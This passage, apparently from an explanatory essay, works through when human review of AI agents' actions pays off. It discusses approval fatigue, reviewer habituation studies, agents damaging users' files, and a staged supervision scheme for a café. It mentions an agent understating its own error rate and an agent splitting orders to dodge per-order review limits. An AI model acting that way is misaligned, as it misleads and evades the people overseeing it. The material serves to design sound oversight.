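0.04 × $300 × 0.7 = $8.40,

so it is worth doing if it costs $5. But if the agent claims that only 1% of its orders contain an error, the saving looks like $2.10, and the shop wrongly skips the review. Over 1,000 orders, that mistake would cost it $3,400.

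The error rate should therefore come from records, not from the agent. If someone thoroughly checks 200 finished orders and finds eight mistakes, 4% is a reasonable first estimate. An ordinary reviewer who catches 70% of errors would find only five or six of the eight, so a shop that relies on routine reviews has to divide its observed error rate by 0.7.

Rare errors can still justify a careful review if they are expensive enough. A three-year lease at $7,500 a month, like the one for the boutique in San Francisco, commits the tenant to $270,000. If there is a one in 1,000 chance of an error that wastes all of it, a review that catches 70% of such errors is worth $189.

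### When reviewers stop looking

The calculation also depends on how carefully the reviewer reads. If a tired reviewer catches only 30% of the errors in those $300 orders, the saving falls to $3.60, less than the $5 the review costs. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends 500. After 300 harmless requests, the person receiving 500 is likely to approve a harmful one without noticing. Sending more actions for review can therefore make the work less safe.

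There is some evidence that people approve more of agents' work as they review more of it. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents for public software projects. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the reviewers' earliest and latest reviews, and tended to fall most among the people whose approvals rose most.

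Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they didn't measure the quality of the agents' code and can't rule out that it improved. Approvals of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general, but this is also consistent with the agents' code getting better. Most reviews still didn't end in approval, so few reviewers can have been approving everything automatically.

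*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, and finds that problems with the user's review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but the file could contain any instructions. Because the reports cover only accidents, they can't show how often approval prompts prevent them.

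Reviewers may also lose the ability to judge the work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that people who rely on automated output can stop forming their own view of a task and gradually lose the skills to check it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that reviewers rotate between tasks, regularly do the work without AI, and never approve work they benefit from. A manager can measure attention by slipping known mistakes into the queue. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20, *d* is about 70%.

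### Assigning the supervision

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity have described approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking people to approve each action. It lists alternatives such as having people review a plan before the agent starts and having the agent flag irreversible actions. Together with the review rule, these alternatives suggest an order for setting up supervision at a business like the Stockholm café.

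1. List the constraints. Someone who knows the café writes down that it has no stove, when a person with a key is there, and what the agent may not do in an employee's name. Agents rarely ask about rules they haven't seen, so this is probably the most valuable hour a person can spend.

2. Mark the irreversible actions, such as signing a lease, dismissing someone or writing to the police. A person approves these beforehand, however confident the agent is.

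3. Automate the checks that a program can do. It can compare a delivery time with the staff rota, or refuse an order until the agent has looked up the cost, much like the set procedures in Project Vend. As with plan checkers, this catches only the faults that somebody thought to include, but a program doesn't get tired.

4. Set spending limits. With a 4% error rate, a 70% chance of catching an error and a $5 review, checking an order pays if a mistake would waste more than about $180 (5 / (0.04 × 0.7)). The agent can place smaller orders alone. It also needs a weekly limit, because otherwise it could place 20 orders of $170 and spend $3,400 without any review.

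5. Reserve people for the rest, such as questions of taste, unusual requests from customers and the agent's own calls for help. Each request should say what the action will change and whether anyone can reverse it. People should also check a random sample of the work that nobody reviewed, since the error rate will change when the model or the job does.

These rules might still have allowed the order for 120 eggs, because it was probably small enough for the agent to place alone. But the loss would also have been small, and the baristas could have added a rule about the stove the same day.
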